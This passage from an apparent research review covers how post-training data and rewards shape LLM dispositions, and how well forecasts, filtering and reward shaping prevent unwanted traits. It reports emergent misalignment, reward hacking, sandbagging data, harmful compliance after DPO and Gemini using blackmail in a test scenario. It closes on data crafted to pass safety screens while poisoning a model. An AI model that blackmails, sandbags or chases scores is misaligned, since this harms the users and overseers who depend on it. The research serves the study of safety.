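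Four models would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its score. Jared Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The result seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that larger models became more misaligned after training on bad advice. Both could be true if stronger models generalize more from whatever they are taught, good or bad. Pre-training strength would then help predict the size of a shift, but predicting its direction would require knowing the data or the reward.

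Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that supervised fine-tuning drives many of Gemini's safety properties. This suggests a simple baseline for forecasting the effects of RL: measuring a model's dispositions after the supervised stage and predicting that they will stay the same. The study of values in OLMo 3 7B also supports this baseline, since the model's scores changed little during RL.

The baseline would fail in the cases that matter most to a developer. OpenAI's experiments produced emergent misalignment by rewarding bad answers, and companies can reward bad answers by accident. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, each with its own tasks and grader. Jared Kaplan warns that with intense training, a flaw in even one environment can lead to misaligned behavior or a habit of chasing scores. Some recent incidents involved faulty environments.

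Researchers have begun to measure how RL changes dispositions while a run is under way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Let s be the trait score of an answer, T the average score, and ω the factor by which training changes the answer's probability. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

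The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when training favors answers that show the trait. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for a trait such as flattery if the score depends only on the text. Suppose 10% of answers are flattering and an update makes each of them 1.3 times as likely. The selection term is then 0.03, and the share of flattering answers rises to 13%.

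The researchers compared this calculation with changes measured directly between checkpoints. In one set of runs, they varied how often hints in the prompt were correct and tracked how much wrong hints influenced the model. But ω compares the model after an update with the model before it, so the calculation explains a change that has already happened. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method that measures the training pressures that make a trait more common.

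There does not yet appear to be a published test in which researchers forecast a disposition from the starting model, completed an RL run, and compared the two. The Price equation suggests how they could. The exponential tilt gives an estimate of ω from the reward alone, and for small changes the selection term becomes

ΔT ≈ Cov(r, s)/β

A forecaster would sample answers from the starting model, score each one for reward r and for the trait, and calculate the covariance. If 10% of answers are flattering and average 0.1 more reward than the others, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Dividing by β = 0.5 gives a forecast rise of 1.8 percentage points in the share of flattering answers. Like the tilt itself, the forecast applies only to prompts like those in training. It would also miss any trick too rare to appear in the sample, even if that trick emerged thousands of steps into training.

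## Retraining on altered data to test the forecasts

A forecast can match the outcome of a run without identifying its cause. Suppose a dataset of sycophantic business advice is also full of exclamation marks. A forecaster that only counts exclamation marks would correctly predict a sycophantic model, but deleting them from the data would make the model little less sycophantic. Altering the data and training again is therefore a harder test of a forecast than checking whether it correlates with outcomes. It is the equivalent of the designed experiments that Johnson recommended to drug chemists.

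Deleting examples leaves the model with less training, which can weaken any behavior, so researchers should compare the filtered run with one that loses the same number of examples at random. They should also check that the filtered run still teaches what it was meant to teach. When Rosser and Lee tried to remove several behaviors from an OLMo 3 model, one filter seemed to stop the model from bringing up ethical theories. But that run had barely turned the model into an assistant, and the model scored low on every other behavior too.

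### Preference pairs that taught harmful compliance

The clearest success involved OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. It refused most harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how two researchers searched the 378,000 preference pairs for the ones responsible.

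They first collected 150 such requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They ran both answers through the pre-DPO model, subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer, and averaged these differences into one direction v. For each training pair, they computed the same kind of difference d between the preferred and rejected responses, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of d and v.

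In the top pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways, reran DPO on each version, and tested the resulting models on 120 requests from real users.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
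| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not hurt the model's mathematics or instruction following, or make it refuse more harmless requests. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by either of two other rankings, one based on gradients and one on a language model's toxicity ratings, reduced harmful responses less, although both rankings did better for the smallest deletions. They also cost more to compute, at $320 and $500 compared with about $30 for the original.

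Removing pairs gives the best evidence about the cause, even though swapping their labels had a larger effect. Swapping trains the model to refuse on 30,000 pairs, which could make it safer even if the original pairs had done no harm. The ranking is also a diagnosis rather than a forecast, because the direction v came from answers the model gave after DPO. To use the method before training, a developer would have to guess the behavior and write example answers.

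### Four ways to block an unwanted lesson

Bhalla and colleagues did start from a forecast. After their concept test had flagged unwanted behaviors in the Dolci preference data, they tried to stop DPO from teaching them. If the reward is a sum of parts for different concepts, as they assume, canceling one part should leave the model to learn the rest. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways of doing this:

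- Filtering deletes the examples that show the concept, or only the tokens that do.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the concept. The instruction already makes the concept likely, so training has less reason to build it into the weights, and developers leave the instruction out afterwards.
- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, for the same reason.
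- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the concept's score s from the reward, giving r′ = r − λs.

In the flattery example from the section on theory, an extra reward of 1.5 for flattering answers raised their share from 2% to 29% at β = 0.5. Reward shaping can prevent this increase. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every flattering answer would raise the share to only about 5%, subtracting 1.5 would keep it at 2%, and subtracting 2 would push it below 1%.

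The researchers planted traits in the data, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, by changing the responses to 5% of the prompts. The interventions then reduced these traits substantially, though deleting tokens was less reliable for traits spread over a whole response. The test shows that the interventions can work when researchers know the cause.

Results on the unaltered data were weaker. DPO had made four models more willing to answer harmful requests. Only reward shaping reversed this fairly consistently without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from this experiment. Steering worked poorly when they applied it to the preferred responses, because training weakened the effect of the refusal direction. It worked better on the rejected responses, from which the model had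 been learning not to refuse.

Related behaviors were hard to separate. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, including tables and emojis, usually declined too. Interventions using SAE features were more selective but removed less of the formatting.

The researchers also tried to prevent the four narrow behaviors they had forecast: dead links, praise for bad physics, naming benchmarks, and the odd fan fiction. They report only the best intervention for each, and even then only the dead links fell by a statistically reliable amount. Deleting the fan-fiction examples did not stop DPO from making the model more willing to write such stories. They found many more of these stories in the supervised data from the previous stage, and suggest that other, related preference pairs were enough to bring out the behavior. The forecast was therefore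 right about the behavior, but the preference pairs identified in it were not the whole cause.

Successful reward shaping is weak evidence that a forecast is right about the cause of a behavior, because a large enough penalty can suppress the behavior whatever its cause. The researchers also used the method in reverse to make a model more playful than ordinary DPO did. Filtering is less flexible but tests the data more directly.

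### Filtering with the benchmark's forecaster

Chen and colleagues built a filter from the forecasting signals in their benchmark. In each round, the system estimates the risk of every failure mode. A classifier is then given each example along with the forecast, and it deletes examples that clearly show a flagged behavior. The rounds continue until no estimated risk exceeds its level for benign data.

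The first test of the classifier used 1,000 examples of known quality. Half were benign, a quarter contained sycophantic business advice, and a quarter contained sandbagging, which here means deliberately weak answers to coding questions. The forecast raised the share of sandbagging examples caught from 2% to 21%. A more neutral prompt without the forecast caught 9%, so part of the gain may have come from the wording.

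The main test used 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the full set and on the filtered set, which had 244 conversations removed. They then measured how much each run increased misaligned multiple-choice answers, averaged over 15 failure modes, with decreases counted as zero. Filtering reduced this increase on all four models in the main comparison. As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned three of those models after removing 244 conversations at random. The table gives the increases for these three models in percentage points.

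| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three, random deletion worked better than the filter. The order was the same when the forecaster independently selected conversations a second time, so one unlucky selection does not explain the result. On Qwen3.5-4B, deleting a random quarter of some ordinary conversations doubled misalignment. Such a deletion should not have that effect, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as the effects of filtering. Qwen3.5-4B was the only model on which filtering lowered misalignment by more than half a point, and Chen and colleagues consider a change of about half a point too small to matter.

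The filter helped more when the data contained more to remove. After the researchers replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the increase in misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron. Deleting half the data at random did not help.

They also tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one model talks to the fine-tuned model for up to 30 turns and another rates how concerning its behavior is, from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations per version, the average rating was 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it, a difference well within the uncertainty. The filtered version also did no better in ten-turn audits. The filter may have reduced misaligned answers to the kind of question that the forecaster learned to predict, but left the model's behavior in conversation unchanged.

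### Behaviors that survive filtering

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* suggests that supervised data causes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits. If supervised data causes a trait, removing the responsible examples should reduce it. Rosser and Lee tested this on seven broad behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

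Rosser and Lee started with the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning and trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 of the supervised examples. They then ranked the examples by their likely contribution to each behavior, using four kinds of method: a language model that read the examples, a probe (a classifier trained on activations), a comparison of activations before and after training, and influence functions. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples and trained again.

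Only refusal responded clearly to targeted removal. For the other behaviors, it was generally no better than random removal and often worse. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the 10% of examples that ranked highest did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the share of answers that used bold text did not fall.

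The ranking methods can work. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then used each ranking to choose which half of the data to remove.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Random half | 13.9% |
| Top half by influence functions | 12.2% |
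| Top half by activations | 6.1% |
| Top half by the probe | 2.7% |
| Top half by the language model's reading | 0.0% |

The difference may be that the broad behaviors did not depend on particular examples. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, most of the behaviors still appeared, though some were weaker. Refusal did not increase, but it did when the coding data also included the examples ranked highest for refusal. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had learned several versions of an assistant's character before this stage, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work bring out the whole character. Starting from an earlier checkpoint made filtering somewhat more effective, which fits this explanation.

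The shortened training limits what can be concluded from this result. Only about half of the resulting model's answers were usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the released model. Filtering might work differently in a full run, where the model has more time to learn habits from specific examples.

### Replacing the teacher instead of deleting its answers

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists seven possible explanations:

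1. The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalizes from them.
2. Subliminal learning passes on the trait through unrelated text.
3. The model learned a "Gemini" character in pre-training, and fine-tuning data that identifies it as Gemini brings out the whole character.
4. The examples left after filtering still fit a character that has the trait.
5. The training prompts do not cover the relevant situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training.
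6. Some prompts produce the trait even when the answers to them are good.
7. Pre-training fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

To narrow these down, the researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's supervised data and changed only the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. They measured three traits of the ordinary Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is really 2026, using blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says it is wrong.

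The new model still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when it was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It largely did neither when trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. Since the prompts and the starting model were the same, the answers must have made the difference, which counts against the last three explanations for these two traits. Subliminal learning is also unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share starting weights. Negative emotion, however, fell when the prompts changed, whichever model wrote the answers.

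The researchers then looked for small sets of prompts that mattered most. For date confusion they chose the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where either teacher played a role. They found the same pattern in both cases:

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Present |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
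| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

Replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's on about 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. This is probably because, without examples of how to respond to a date, the model generalizes from Gemini's answers to other prompts, which are consistent with the same trait. OLMo's answers give the model examples of different behavior.

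For a developer, replacing answers may therefore be a better remedy than deleting them. As with swapped labels, a successful replacement shows only that the new answers can prevent the trait, not that the old ones were its only source. Blackmail in particular seemed to have many sources, since almost every set of prompts the researchers tried affected it. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased it.

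### How a forecast for a dataset can be right while the blame for its rows is wrong

These experiments test row-level predictions, which describe how a model's behavior would change if particular rows (single training examples) were missing from the data. Such predictions are more demanding than most forecasts, which are dataset-level and cover only the result of training on all the data. A dataset-level forecast can be right even if every row-level prediction is wrong.

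One reason is redundancy. Suppose n examples in a dataset promote a behavior, and its rate after training is

rate = 40% × (1 − e^(−n/1000))

If 6,000 of 10,000 training examples promote a behavior, the rate of that behavior after fine-tuning is 39.9%. Removing 1,000 of the 6,000 lowers the rate only to 39.7%, and removing 5,000 still leaves it at 25.3%. A forecast of a large rise from the full dataset is correct, but a filter that removes 1,000 of these examples will seem to have failed, even though every example it removed promotes the behavior.

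*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* provides evidence of such redundancy, and also of differences between examples. The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, ranked the examples using influence functions, and retrained it without some of them, with 12 runs for each version. Models trained on the full dataset gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate, and removing the most influential fifth lowered it to only about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, so those examples seem to have diluted the effect of the others.

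Differences between training examples were much clearer when the model trained on only a few of them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports misalignment rates from about 20% to 60% after training on 5% of the data, depending on which examples the researchers chose. A general harmfulness classifier predicted some of these differences, but removing the fifth of the full dataset that it rated most harmful had no significant effect. The influence rankings also worked best on the model that produced them, so an example's influence depends partly on the starting model. Producing the rankings required a model that was already misaligned, because the researchers computed influence from its answers.

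An example can be closely related to a behavior without causing it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified SAE features that could make aligned models misbehave when strengthened, raising the misalignment rate to 62% in one model. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same content did, even in other models, after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. The form or wording of the examples evidently mattered as well as the subject, so a filter that looks only for villainous content could remove the wrong text.

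Chen and colleagues' forecaster could have both problems. They fitted its formula to the outcomes of whole runs, which don't show which rows mattered. It may identify hazardous datasets by examples that accompany the harm but do not cause it. Chen and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one reason their filter did not clearly improve behavior in conversations. To predict the effects of rows, a forecaster would need results from runs with different parts of the data removed or replaced, and those runs are expensive. Retraining took most of the time and money in Rosser and Lee's project.

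### The limits of screening

Even a judgment about a whole dataset can fail when the harmful version looks much like the harmless one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two datasets that teach a model the same false facts. The one that describes a world in which the facts are true misaligned the model less. The researchers saw no difference in harmful content between the two, and neither text filters nor detectors that used the model's activations identified which would misalign the model more. Activations along an "evil" direction, for example, were about the same for both.

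An attacker can make forecasting even harder. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can be optimized to pass a safety screen and still misalign a model, much as an optimizer exploits the errors of a surrogate. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, so screening each data source separately is not enough either.
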